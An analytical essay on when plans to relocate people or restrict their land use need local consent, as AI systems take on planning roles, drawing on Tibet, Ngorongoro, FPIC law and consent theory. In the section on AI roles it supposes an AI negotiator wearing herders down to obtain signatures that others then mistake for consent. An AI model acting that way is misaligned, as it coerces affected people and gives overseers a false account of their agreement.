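# Local consent and AI systems that pursue large-scale improvements

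## The question and an example

Local consent means that the people who live on a piece of land, or make their living from it, agree to a plan that would change it. Governments, lenders and conservation bodies have argued for decades about when a plan needs that consent, mostly over dams, parks and resettlement schemes. The question now applies to AI systems too, because some governments have begun to give AI a role in planning and administration. A system asked to raise the welfare of a whole region may well produce a plan that some people there refuse.

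Such plans commonly take one of three forms. Relocation moves people off the land. A grazing ban can leave them their houses but close the pasture they live from. A land-use mandate sets what owners or users may do with their land, for instance by requiring trees where they now grow maize. In all three forms, the hard cases are those where a plan would really benefit a large number of people but harm a smaller group who refuse it. Almost anyone would agree, without needing a theory of consent, that it is wrong to flood a valley with a dam to enrich a minister's relative.

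Aggregate welfare is the sum of everyone's gains and losses from a plan, by whatever measure of wellbeing is used. The local community is the people who live on, or make their living from, the land the plan would change. In a hard case, the plan would raise aggregate welfare but the local community refuses it.

Governments face this situation, or say they do, fairly often. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that since 2016 officials in the Tibet Autonomous Region had relocated or begun to relocate 500 villages with more than 140,000 residents. Officials say the moves will improve livelihoods and protect the environment, and government policy requires every household in a village to agree. In one village, 200 of 262 households at first did not want to move to a site nearly 1,000 kilometres away; the government says they all later agreed. Human Rights Watch found no village scheduled for relocation,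 and no resident of one, that had managed to stay. The evidence comes largely from official Chinese media. Because these outlets have a strong incentive to play down reluctance, their reports of it are more believable, but they cannot show how common it was across all 500 villages.

In Tanzania, two presidential commissions endorsed a plan in 2026 to relocate Maasai herders from the Ngorongoro Conservation Area. The government says the moves are voluntary and necessary to curb environmental damage, according to CIVICUS's *The government should recognise the Maasai as conservationists rather than a threat* (2026). A United Nations watchdog disputes that they are voluntary. It told Tanzania to stop forced evictions and said that Maasai who opposed them had repeatedly faced arbitrary arrest and harassment, according to The Standard's *Tanzania must stop forced evictions of Maasai*. In Mwananchi's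 *Ndoinyo ataja kitakachomaliza changamoto Ngorongoro*, the area's member of parliament, Yannick Ndoinyo, says that many residents support conservation, the plan's stated aim, but do not want to move.

### The pasture case

Real cases come with disputed facts, and a reader who doubts the facts can avoid the question of principle. The pasture case is an invented example, so its facts can be taken as given.

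An AI agent works for a regional ministry responsible for a degraded river basin. The agent's best plan is to ban grazing on the upper pastures and move the 2,000 herders who use them to a town. Ending the grazing would reduce floods and dust for the 100,000 people who live downstream.

| | Herders | People downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly income, each | $2,000 | $6,000 |
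| Yearly change, each | −$1,500 | +$60 |
| Change as a share of income | −75% | +1% |
| Yearly change for the whole group | −$3 million | +$6 million |
| View of the plan | 85% refuse | 70% in favour |

Suppose for now that the forecasts are correct and the basin as a whole gains $3 million a year. The plan would still break even if each person downstream gained only $30. But each herder's loss equals the gains of 25 people downstream, and the plan comes out ahead only because there are 50 people downstream for every herder.

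The herders would also lose a vote. They make up about 2% of the basin's population. If all 2,000 voted against the plan, along with everyone downstream who does not favour it, it would still pass with nearly 69%. The plan would therefore produce a net financial gain and win a majority, even though 1,700 people whose living it would take away have said no.

Money alone does not explain opinion in the basin. Thirty thousand people downstream do not support the plan even though it would pay them, and some of them may think the ban is unfair to the herders. Three hundred herders do not refuse the plan even though it would cost them most of their income, perhaps in some cases because they are tired of herding.

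Dollars are a crude measure of welfare here. A dollar probably matters more to somebody who lives on $2,000 a year than to somebody who lives on $6,000, and the table leaves out the loss of a home or of work that a person knows how to do. But the size of the herders' loss is plausible. From 2003, the Chinese government moved herders from the headwaters of the Yangtze, Yellow and Mekong rivers to the edges of towns so the grassland could recover. Feng found in *The Tibetan Plateau* that the herders' living standards fell because nothing adequate replaced the livelihoods they had left.

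### What the AI system does, and for whom

"An AI system pursues the plan" can mean several things, most of which fall under four roles. How much the herders' refusal should matter to the system may depend on its role.

An adviser answers questions. Officials ask how much a grazing ban would reduce flooding, the system gives an estimate, and they draw up whatever plan they like. A planner produces the plan itself by comparing many options against a goal and ranking them. *Multi-Objective Quantile-Based Reinforcement Learning for Modern Urban Planning*, by Pelcner, Marcolino and colleagues, describes a research system of this kind, which proposes where to convert land to housing. A negotiator explains the plan to the herders, hears their objections, makes offers and asks for signatures. An agent carries out the plan by cancelling grazing permits, booking the lorries, assigning the flats in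 town and releasing the payments.

These roles differ mainly in how many human decisions stand between the system's output and a herder's loss. An adviser's bad estimate has to get past officials, who may notice the mistake or simply dislike the answer, whereas a cancelled permit takes effect at once. The negotiator is different because it can do harm through the agreement itself. It could obtain 2,000 signatures by wearing people down, and everyone later in the process would then believe that the herders had consented.

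One system can fill all four roles, and a ministry short of staff will be tempted to let it. Combining the roles of planner and negotiator is especially suspect. A human official who designed a plan and then had to report honestly on whether people accepted it would have a conflict of interest. An AI system has no career to protect, but if it is instructed to get the best plan adopted, it will treat the herders' refusal as an obstacle.

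The other distinction is between principals and affected people. A principal is a person or body whose instructions an AI system is meant to follow. In the pasture case, the agent's principal is the ministry and, in a sense, also the company that developed the underlying model, since developers write rules on what their models may do for customers. The affected people are those whose lives the plan changes, which includes both the herders and the 100,000 people downstream. Neither group instructs the agent. When the agent acts as negotiator, a herder may talk with it for hours and come to treat it as a neutral go-between, even though it works for the ministry.

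The ministry's sum includes the herders' full $3 million loss, so the agent isn't ignoring them. But being counted gives them no power to stop the plan, and the dispute is about whether they should have that power. The dispute would remain even if the agent were perfectly obedient and the ministry perfectly fair-minded.

### What AI adds to an old problem

Ministries moved herders long before they had computers, but AI changes three things, to different degrees.

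The first is speed. In late 2026, AI agents finish work that takes a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by the time a human expert would need for them. Its latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

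METR's established measurements mostly use tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals that a computer can score. Much of a basin plan is not like that. METR also tried work that calls for judgment, asking models to design tests for its own research, and its staff found none of the results good enough to use, Faisal reports. The best model was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Working out what a pasture is worth to the people who live from it looks closer to designing these tests than to the computer-scored tasks. If so, a ministry should expect detailed and competent plans, delivered quickly, that are weakest in the judgments the herders would contest.

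The herders still need as much time as before to hear about the plan, meet (some of them are up on the pasture with the animals), argue and settle on an answer. When a ministry had to wait years for a single resettlement study, it unintentionally gave them that time. With an agent that can redraft the plan overnight, they lose it unless someone decides to add it back. The agent's speed could also help them, because it could talk with all 2,000 herders in the time a human team needs to visit a few dozen.

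The second change is scale. The United Arab Emirates aims to convert half of its government operations within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026) reports that the programme covers strategy and policy as well as services. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes a shared platform on which ministries will be able to build and run their agents. The UAE is unusually ambitious and has not yet met its target, but the plan makes the general worry concrete. The same few models can advise many ministries in many countries, and if a model tends to value a herd only at the income it brings in, that error turns up in every basin at once. Past fashions in development policy also repeated errors in many places, but they spread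 more slowly, and local officials adapted them to local circumstances, sometimes for the better.

The last change concerns standing, meaning a recognised claim to decide for other people. Voters can remove a minister. A village elder holds office by custom and has to keep living among the people the decision affects. An AI system has no electoral or customary standing of its own, and any authority it has comes from its principal.

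Civil servants and hired consultants also act on borrowed authority without being elected, so one can object that this is nothing new. The objection seems right for an AI system that only advises, because officials make the decisions and answer for them. It is weaker for an AI agent that carries out a plan. A human official can refuse to sign an eviction notice, or sign it and later face the family in court. A policy that needs hundreds of such officials therefore depends on their willingness to go along with it, and replacing them with one agent removes that informal check.

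### The parts of the question

The question of whether the ministry's agent may go ahead with the grazing ban combines four separate disagreements, and people who give the same answer often have different ones in mind.

One question is what counts as consent. Suppose that officials repeatedly visit the herders' homes, hint that the clinic will close, and collect 2,000 signatures. If those signatures count as consent, the pasture case is settled and the ban can start. If they do not, one has to explain what is missing, and whether a large enough payment would invalidate an agreement as a threat does.

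The next question is whose consent is needed. The herders' is the obvious answer, but it is unclear whether that means each herder, a majority of them or a council that speaks for them all. Each option treats the 300 who do not refuse differently. The people downstream also have a claim because they live with the floods, and a rule that lets 1,700 people decide for 102,000 needs to be justified.

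If the right people have been asked and have truly refused, it is still an open question whether anything can outweigh their refusal. Three million dollars a year might be enough, might not be, or might be enough only after the ministry has tried every cheaper plan and compensated the herders for their losses. The herders know the slopes better than the ministry does, so their refusal could also be a sign that the forecasts are wrong, in which case the benefits may be smaller than the table shows.

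Answers to the other three questions do not settle what the AI should do. Even if the ministry has every right to impose the ban, it may be a mistake to let an AI agent obtain the signatures or send out the eviction notices. If the ministry has no such right but gives the order anyway, the agent could comply, object and then comply, or decline. Each response would give a different amount of power to a system that nobody in the basin chose.

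## What counts as consent

People consent when they permit something that would otherwise wrong them and that they were free to refuse. A guest and a trespasser may walk through the same door and sit in the same chair, and differ only in that the owner invited the guest. In the pasture case, closing a herder's pasture wrongs that herder unless something justifies it, and the herder's consent would remove the complaint. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), attributed this power to the consenting person's state of mind. Others also require an outward sign, and a ministry needs one anyway, because its officials have no other way to tell whether the herder consents.

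Consent is different from preference. A herder might want to move to town but refuse to sign until the neighbours get a fair offer, or might love the pasture but sign for the sake of the people downstream. Acquiescence, or putting up with a plan because resistance looks useless or dangerous, is not consent either, though it can look the same from outside. Consultation also falls short of consent, because it asks for people's views without giving them the power to stop the plan. So although 300 herders in the table of the pasture case do not refuse the ban, that does not mean that 300 have agreed to it.

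Consent counts only if the person can understand the choice, knows what the plan involves and what happens without it, and is free to refuse. In medical ethics, where much of this thinking developed, patients can also change their minds until the operation begins. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of "informed consent" in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). The first is a person's own authorisation, given with understanding and without control by others. The second is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signed form, so a ministry could collect 2,000 signed forms without anyone having given consent in the first sense.

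Freedom to refuse is the condition that causes the most trouble. Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) and Alan Wertheimer's book of the same name (1987) distinguish threats from offers by what happens to the person who refuses. A threat leaves that person worse off than they would or should have been, while an offer adds an option without changing the consequences of refusing. If officials hint that the clinic will close unless the herders agree, that is a threat, provided the herders had a claim to the clinic. A payment of $5,000 a year is an offer, even if it is very hard to turn down. The difficulty is in setting the baseline against which refusal is judged. Suppose the ministry has let the wells on the upper pastures decay for ten years and now offers flats with running water. Whether that is generosity or pressure depends on whether the ministry owed the herders working wells.

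It is also harder to reverse a decision about land than to cancel surgery. The ministry can reissue a grazing permit, but a family that has sold its herd cannot easily use one. So a signature given before anyone has lived in the town for a winter deserves less weight than one that families can still reverse.

### Silence

John Locke wanted government to rest on consent, but most people never sign anything that authorises their government. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a state's territory, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. By that reasoning, the herders consented long ago. But Locke also wrote that a government may not take people's property without their own consent, and then counted the consent of a majority of their representatives as theirs. The 100,000 people downstream could then consent on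 the herders' behalf.

David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying aboard does not mean that the man consents to the captain's rule.

Silence can still amount to consent. A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), gives the example of a company chairman who announces a new meeting time and asks the board for objections. Nobody speaks, and this counts as agreement because everyone knew that a question was open and for how long, objecting was easy, and nobody would have suffered badly for doing so. Staying on a pasture meets none of these conditions, but failing to answer a ministry's letter might meet them if the letter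 arrived, was in a language the herder reads, and said what silence would mean.

### "They would agree if they understood"

Officials who meet a refusal often say that people would agree if they understood the plan. The best-known philosophical theories of hypothetical agreement use it to find fair general rules, not to show that a particular person has authorised a particular loss. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would occupy in it. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), asked which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Neither theory obviously favours the ministry. Scanlon compares objections person by person, and a herder who loses $1,500 out of $2,000 has a much stronger objection than a neighbour who forgoes $60.

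The claim about understanding is about what these herders would say if they knew more. The best case for it starts with an unconscious patient who needs surgery. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon is right to operate without consent, because the patient would have agreed. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill adds the example of a man about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. A passer-by who seizes him does not really interfere with his liberty, since he does not want to fall into the river. If consent matters because it lets people live by their own values, then a refusal based on a false belief may serve those values badly. For example, if the herders refuse mainly because they believe the town has no school, when it has a good one, accepting their refusal would defeat what they care about most.

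These cases differ from the grazing ban, though, because the herders, unlike the patient, can answer. Mill's passer-by may stop the man long enough to tell him about the bridge, but if the bridge is only risky, Mill lets him cross. So a false belief about the school is a reason to show the herders the school and ask again. If they still refuse after seeing it, either the prediction was wrong or "understood" is being used to mean "agreed".

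Ronald Dworkin made a related objection in a 1973 essay on Rawls, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. An owner might have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning its value, but that gives nobody the right to take it for $100 on Wednesday. David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), defends a more limited role for hypothetical consent. He separates having the final say over one's life from living in line with one's deepest commitments, and argues that hypothetical consent bears on the second. That seems about right. Hypothetical consent can guide a rescuer when a flood is hours away and nobody can reach the herders, but it cannot replace their answer to a plan that takes months to carry out.

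David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) proposes what Estlund calls normative consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured, and he refuses to take orders. Estlund argues that because the refusal is wrong, it has no effect, and the passenger is under the attendant's authority just as if he had agreed. A ministry could make the same argument about herders who refuse while others live with floods. But losing three-quarters of an income is a much greater sacrifice than helping for an afternoon, so the herders' refusal is harder to call wrong, particularly when each person downstream gains 1%. Even a wrongful refusal does not always justify force. Doctors may not take bone marrow from someone who refuses to donate it to a dying cousin, even if refusing is wrong.

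### The legal standard

The most developed legal standard for consent is free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), under which Indigenous peoples agree to or refuse a project before it begins. Its main sources are a convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, and the lending rules of the World Bank and its private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation (IFC). These sources differ most on what happens after a refusal.

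| Source | Force | What needs agreement | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 169 (1989), article 16 | Binds states that ratify it | Relocation | The state may still relocate people after legal procedures in which they have effective representation |
| *Saramaka v. Suriname* (2007) | Binds Suriname, guides later cases | Large projects with a major impact on the people's territory | The state has not met its duty to obtain consent |
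| UN Declaration (2007), article 10 | Not a treaty | Relocation | No relocation |
| UN Declaration, articles 19 and 32 | Not a treaty | Laws and measures; projects on Indigenous land | Not stated |
| IFC Performance Standard 7 (2012) | Condition of finance for companies | Relocation, harm to customary land, harm to critical cultural heritage | The company has not met the standard |
| World Bank Standard 7 (2016) | Condition of loans to governments | Much the same as the IFC's list | The Bank stops processing the parts of the project concerned |

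Both lending standards state that FPIC has no universally accepted definition, and neither requires unanimity. They also require consent in some cases that article 10 of the Declaration, which concerns relocation, does not cover. For example, a ministry could close the pasture without relocating anyone, then wait for families to leave because they had lost their income. The lenders' rules would still require consent, because the closure would adversely affect land under customary use.

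### "Free": the Tibetan relocations

On paper, relocating a whole village in Tibet requires more agreement than the World Bank does, since every household must consent. Human Rights Watch's *Educate the Masses to Change Their Minds*, the full report behind the 2024 findings on Tibet, examined how officials obtain that consent. China bars nearly all independent researchers from the region, so the report relies mainly on about 1,000 articles in official media, along with academic studies and a few accounts passed on by Tibetans abroad. Official statistics suggest that the authorities will have relocated more than 930,000 rural Tibetans between 2000 and 2025, about 76% of them since 2016. Of the people relocated since 2016, 140,000 are in whole-village moves and 567,000 are in programmes for individual households.

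Officials usually try to persuade people in stages. They first survey the village and ask people about their worries and hopes. They then return to present relocation as the answer, offering money and sometimes a tour of the new houses. Households that still decline get visits at home, sometimes from increasingly senior officials. In Amdo County, officials visited each reluctant family more than a dozen times and then reported that 100% had moved voluntarily. In one village in Metog County, 11 of 31 households held out for at least three years.

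The Chinese government maintains that people want to move. A 2018 white paper says that the poor strongly wish to relocate and lack only the means. In 2020 Wu Yingjie, then the Communist Party's top official in the region, acknowledged that some elders had been hard to persuade. But he said that officials had publicised the policy, people had been convinced by what they saw at the new sites, and all had moved voluntarily. The government also denied any coercion in 2007, when Human Rights Watch criticised earlier relocations.

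Governments may try to persuade people, and a tour of a new house gives them useful information. But officials also used methods that count as threats on Wertheimer's test. The party secretary of Chamdo told villagers that once most people had left, the state would build no infrastructure for those who stayed. The secretary also told staff to crack down on anyone who incited others to refuse. In Gonjo County, leaders warned village heads that failing to move first would count as a problem with their "political stance", a serious charge in China. The villagers who signed under these conditions could not safely keep refusing.

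An official survey is rare evidence of how people understood their own agreement to relocate. Of 120 households due to leave a herding area in Tsonyi County in 2017, 40% relocated voluntarily, 57% agreed because they felt obliged to meet the requirements of Party policy, and about 3% were unwilling. If the survey is accurate, more than half acquiesced. The survey covers only one area, and households had reason to sound willing to officials, so the true share of willing households may be lower. Human Rights Watch found that 52 of 328 local news reports on relocation mentioned initial reluctance, but a count of articles is weak evidence of how many villagers were reluctant.

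Requiring every household to agree seems to have made matters worse. Superiors set fixed deadlines and treated relocation as a political task, so one family's refusal could hold up a whole village and damage an official's career. "Otherwise, we ourselves will be in trouble," one township official explained. In the programmes for individual households, people could decline more easily because officials could ask another family, but pressure rose there too when a district fell short of its quota. An AI agent told to obtain 2,000 signatures by June would be in much the same position as the township official, though it would not share the official's fear of getting into trouble.

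Relocation in Tibet fails to meet two other conditions of consent. Officials often promised better incomes, even though studies by Chinese and Tibetan scholars had already found that many relocated people struggled to find steady work. Chinese law also requires people who relocate to demolish their old homes, which removes the easiest way to change their minds.

### "Prior" and "informed": the Philippine rules

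The Philippines has had FPIC in its law since 1997. The Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act defines it as the consensus of all members of a community, reached under their own customary laws, free from outside "manipulation, interference and coercion". On 1 May 2026 the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples announced that it had approved new rules for applying the Act. The commission must consult Congress before publishing and enforcing them.

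Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained a copy of the new rules. The previous rules, from 2012, set no strict deadline for community assemblies and allowed up to two months afterwards to build consensus. For large projects, the new rules require an assembly within 10 days of notification and allow 30 days for consensus. For small projects, those limits are 4 days and 7 days. The commission could also certify that a project lies outside Indigenous land based on property documents, without visiting the site.

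A deadline can be fair. A company has a reasonable interest in getting an answer, and three years of home visits in Metog County show that a process without an end can wear people down too. But a deadline protects a community only if its refusal also ends the matter. *On the Draft 2026 Rules and Procedure*, a briefing by the Philippine legal organisation LRC-KSK, quotes a draft from April that holds the community to time limits but lets a company whose large project is rejected file a motion for reconsideration. LRC-KSK opposes the rules, and the approved version may differ from the draft, but the quoted provisions are specific.

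Several of the clauses treat silence as permission. If a regulator extends a permit without changing the project, a visit to confirm that nobody objects would be enough. That could meet Simmons's conditions if the visitors explained what silence meant and gave people time to respond, though a brief visit to a scattered mountain community probably would not. Another clause relies on the commission's silence rather than the community's, treating an application as approved if the commission fails to act within 30 working days of receiving the report on the consent process.

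The draft also weakens the requirement that consent be informed. The 2012 rules required the team running the process to invite independent experts to the assemblies, at the company's expense. LRC-KSK found no such requirement in the new text, so a community would hear about a mine mostly from the people who want to dig it.

Whether consent is "prior" depends on the stage of the project as well as the number of days. In a 2018 study cited by Human Rights Watch, the UN's expert body on Indigenous rights said that consultation should begin while a project is still being conceived and designed. By that measure, the ministry in the pasture case is already late, because its agent compared the options and chose a grazing ban before any herder had heard of it.

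### "Consent": a veto or a duty to seek agreement

Under articles 19 and 32 of the UN Declaration, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith "in order to obtain" their consent. Governments tend to read this as a duty to try to obtain it. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a middle position in 2009. He argued that article 19 makes consent the aim of consultation and gives no general veto, but that the greater the effect on a people, the stronger the case that the state must obtain their consent. He noted that the Declaration requires consent for relocation and for storing hazardous waste on Indigenous land. *Saramaka* similarly requires consent for large projects with a major impact.

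Those who want a firmer rule reply that if withholding consent changes nothing, the process should be called consultation, and they have a point. They also object to the word "veto" because it suggests an arbitrary power to block other people's business. In their view, a people that refuses a mine on its land is doing what any landowner may do. Their opponents answer that states take land from ordinary owners too, for roads and reservoirs, and that no group can have an unlimited right to stop a project on which many others depend. Article 46 of the Declaration does allow narrow limits to protect the rights of others. So the two sides may disagree less about whether a refusal can ever be overridden than about what the state must justify. If consent is only an aim, the state must show that it tried to obtain it, but if consent is required, the state must show why it may act without it.

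Canadians are now fighting over this difference. Canada voted against the Declaration in 2007 but passed a law in 2021 to implement it. Its constitution protects Indigenous rights, and its Supreme Court has derived a duty to consult from them. In *Haida Nation* (2004), the court said this duty gives no veto over land while a claim is unproven. The House of Commons passed Bill C-39 on 3 December 2026, and the bill now goes to the Senate (Meyer, 2026, *Carney’s Bill C-39 passes in House. What is it?*).

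Bill C-39 aims to complete federal reviews of major projects within a year of receiving all the information. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-39 Introduction* (2026), it would also create a Crown Consultation Hub to coordinate talks with Indigenous peoples, and "Regions of National Interest" based on regional assessments. The Government of Canada (2026) says the changes come "in full respect of Indigenous rights". Kate Gunn, a lawyer whose firm works only for Indigenous peoples, replies in First Peoples Law's *Bill C-39* that the bill mentions neither the UN Declaration nor free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Both statements can be true if respecting Indigenous rights means consulting Indigenous peoples, but the two sides dispute whether it does.

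The same gap appeared a year earlier. The Department of Justice Canada's *Annex C* lists articles 19 and 32 as relevant to the Building Canada Act, part of Bill C-5, and responds to them by describing an obligation to consult. The Assembly of First Nations' *Bill C-5* objects that the act does not require consent.

In CBA National Magazine's *Impossible to uphold Indigenous rights* (2026), two lawyers raise different concerns about the bill. Jeff Langlois sees some promise in the new hub because clients are tired of explaining their history to one unfamiliar office after another, but he worries that its staff will lack the power to decide anything. Kerrie Blaise objects to the use of regional assessments. People in northern Ontario described culturally important sites for a study of the region's future, and under the bill, that study could be used to speed up approvals. They agreed to share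 their knowledge, but nobody asked whether they agreed to that use of it. Similarly, a herder who tells the ministry's agent where the best springs are could have that information used for a purpose they never agreed to.

Some First Nations are using the language of consent regardless of the bill's wording. In autumn 2026, Kebaowek First Nation announced that it would withhold its FPIC for a nuclear waste facility at Chalk River, according to First Peoples Law (2026), which works with Kebaowek. Waste disposal is one of the matters on which the UN Declaration calls for consent outright.

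### Why Indigenous peoples and not every village

A village that is not Indigenous usually has no right to refuse a project. Under the World Bank's general rules on resettlement, people who lose land must be consulted, compensated and helped to restore their livelihoods, but their consent is not required. The UN's 2018 declaration on the rights of peasants likewise asks states to consult peasants but does not require their consent.

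The main argument for the difference is political. Many Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the present state existed, and often did not agree to join it. Article 3 of the UN Declaration recognises their right to self-determination, and consent over land follows more naturally from that right than from the size of anyone's loss. Two further reasons are that governments have a history of taking their land and that a small people can lose every vote. On this view, an ordinary village belongs to the political community that makes the decision, and has to accept some decisions that go against it.

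But two families can lose the same pasture and suffer equally, although only one counts as Indigenous. The legal sources have already widened the category to deal with this. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery in Suriname, so they were not there before colonisation, but the court protected them as a tribal people with their own customs and a collective tie to their land. The World Bank's standard extends to some "historically underserved" communities in sub-Saharan Africa, where governments have often resisted the word "Indigenous". China voted for the UN Declaration but says it has no Indigenous peoples. Human Rights Watch makes its legal case about Tibet mostly under the rules on forced eviction, which protect everyone.

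The pasture case leaves open whether the herders are Indigenous. To decide, the World Bank would consider whether they see themselves as a distinct people, along with their collective attachment to the land, their customary institutions and their language. A Bank loan for the grazing ban would require their consent only if they qualified. Otherwise, the loan could go ahead despite the refusal of 1,700 people, which gives a ministry in a hurry a strong incentive to decide that they do not qualify.

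## Who has to be asked

A ministry can often get the answer it wants by choosing whom to ask. If everyone in the basin votes on the grazing ban, 70,300 of 102,000 people (69%) are in favour, counting the 300 herders who do not refuse as supporters. If only the herders vote, the same 300 make up 15% and the ban fails.

A vote on who should vote does not help, because someone must first decide who takes part in it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) separates three questions: who decides, where the decision applies, and which matters the deciding body may take up. The last is easy to overlook. The ministry could present the grazing ban as a question about how the basin should reduce its floods, which seems to be for everybody who lives there, or about whether these herders should lose their pasture, which seems to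 be for the herders. Its choice of words can therefore favour one electorate.

In practice, somebody usually decides who gets to vote without putting that question to a vote. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) gives the conflict in Northern Ireland as an example. In 1998, Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held separate referendums on the Good Friday Agreement, and the rest of the United Kingdom did not vote. Negotiators had chosen those electorates, and most people accepted the result. A similar pair of votes in the basin, one upstream and one downstream, would defeat the ban.

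### Three grounds for a say

The argument for asking everyone in the basin is that the floods and dust affect them all. Robert Goodin defended this idea, the all-affected principle, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Who is affected by a decision depends on which options the voters consider and which one they choose. To be safe, the electorate must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and Goodin accepts that this could mean nearly everyone in the world.

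Miller objects that a stake in a decision entitles people to fair consideration, but not necessarily to a part in making it. Job candidates have a large stake in who gets the job, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Likewise, the people downstream could insist that the ministry take their floods seriously without having a vote on the herders' pasture. But the same argument also applies to the herders, who would then have to trust the ministry to consider them fairly.

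A different reply is that people should have a say in proportion to their stake, as Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). Suppose votes are proportional to the dollars at stake, and everyone downstream who does not favour the ban votes against it. Each herder would lose 25 times what a person downstream would gain, and so gets 25 votes to that person's one. The ban narrowly passes, by 77,500 votes to 72,500. If votes are instead proportional to the share of income at stake, each herder gets 75 and the ban loses by 92,500 to 157,500. The ban fails once each herder has about 29 votes. Proportional voting is fairer to the herders than a simple headcount, but somebody still has to choose beforehand how to measure a stake, and that choice decides the outcome.

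The main rival is the all-subjected principle, under which people should have a say in the rules that a government can force them to obey. Arash Abizadeh's *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) applied a version of it to immigration, arguing that a state owes a democratic justification to the foreigners its border guards turn away as well as to its citizens. Abizadeh concluded in *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) that the democratic people has no boundary in principle. Goodin made a similar point as an objection to the all-subjected principle, arguing that almost everyone on Earth is subject to many states' laws because states now criminalise terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur. Miller replies that only subjection that shapes people's lives gives them a claim to vote, and that a law most foreigners will never encounter does not shape theirs.

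If only the people a rule restrains could vote on it, the herders alone would seem to get a vote on the grazing ban, since it forbids the people downstream nothing. Factory owners would also get to decide whether to limit their own pollution, and people downstream may well see the herds as a kind of pollution. The more usual version of the principle gives a vote to everyone who lives under the government's laws as a whole. That includes all 102,000 people, and a vote protects the herders very little when they are 2% of the voters. Miller makes the general point that adding a group to an electorate helps that group only if its votes or arguments can change the result.

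A third approach starts from where people live. Anna Stilz, in *Occupancy Rights and the Wrong of Removal* (2013), argues that people have a right to live in a place if they already do or once did, if living there is fundamental to their relationships and pursuits, and if they became attached to it through no fault of their own. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Council, Stilz calls these relationships and pursuits "located life plans". A herder's work, marriage ties and knowledge of the springs, for example, all depend on the pasture. People who took the pasture by driving others off it would fail the last condition, although their grandchildren might not.

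The occupancy argument also applies to the people downstream, who have located life plans that a bad enough flood would destroy. The best reply is to compare how much each side's plans would be disrupted. A gain of 1% of income suggests that the floods are mostly a nuisance, whereas the ban would end herding as a way of life. If the floods were drowning whole villages, occupancy would no longer clearly favour the herders.

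The right of occupancy also does not entitle people to stop all change. Huber and Wolkenstein (2018) apply it to residents of gentrifying cities and conclude that governments should limit the effects of gentrification but need not halt it. Stilz's right may also be too narrow, because it does not clearly cover cases where a ministry closes the pasture without moving anyone. Heyward (2020) therefore proposes a further right against "nonspatial removal", based on the same interest in located life plans.

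None of these principles identifies one electorate for every purpose, but they suggest dividing the question. Everyone in the basin has a good claim to help decide how much flooding to tolerate and how much to pay to reduce it. The decision whether to give up the upper pastures belongs primarily to the people whose lives depend on them.

### The Niyamgiri votes

In 2013, officials in the Indian state of Odisha had to decide who would vote on a proposed bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills. The state's mining corporation planned to dig the bauxite for a refinery owned by the mining company Vedanta. About 8,000 Dongria Kondh, an Indigenous people, live in the hills and worship their deity, Niyam Raja. India's environment ministry refused permission for the mine in 2010, and the corporation went to court.

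In *Orissa Mining Corporation Ltd vs Ministry Of Environment & Forest* (2013), Justice Radhakrishnan, writing for the Supreme Court, gave the village assemblies three months to decide whether people had religious and other rights that the mine would affect. A district judge would certify that neither the company nor the government had influenced them. The environment ministry would then make the final decision on the mine "in the light of" theirs.

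The state government picked 12 villages, seven in Rayagada district and five in Kalahandi. Kalahandi's district collector said that 112 villages lie in the range but only these 12, within a radius of 1.5 kilometres, fall in the mining zone, according to Business Today's *Tribals in Orissa's Niyamgiri hills reject Vedanta's bauxite mining project*. Down To Earth's *Niyamgiri answers* (2013) reports that a local resistance group said the mine would affect all 112. Amnesty International's *India* (2013) called for meetings in all of the 80-odd villages the organisation thought the mine would affect. The national minister for tribal affairs said that limiting the meetings to 12 villages did not comply with the court's order, according to the Economic Times' *Odisha to Hold Gram Sabhas in 12 Villages Only* (2013). Distance from the pit is a sensible measure of who will suffer from dust and blasting,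 but it can miss people who will suffer because the whole range is sacred to them or because the mine dries up streams that run for miles.

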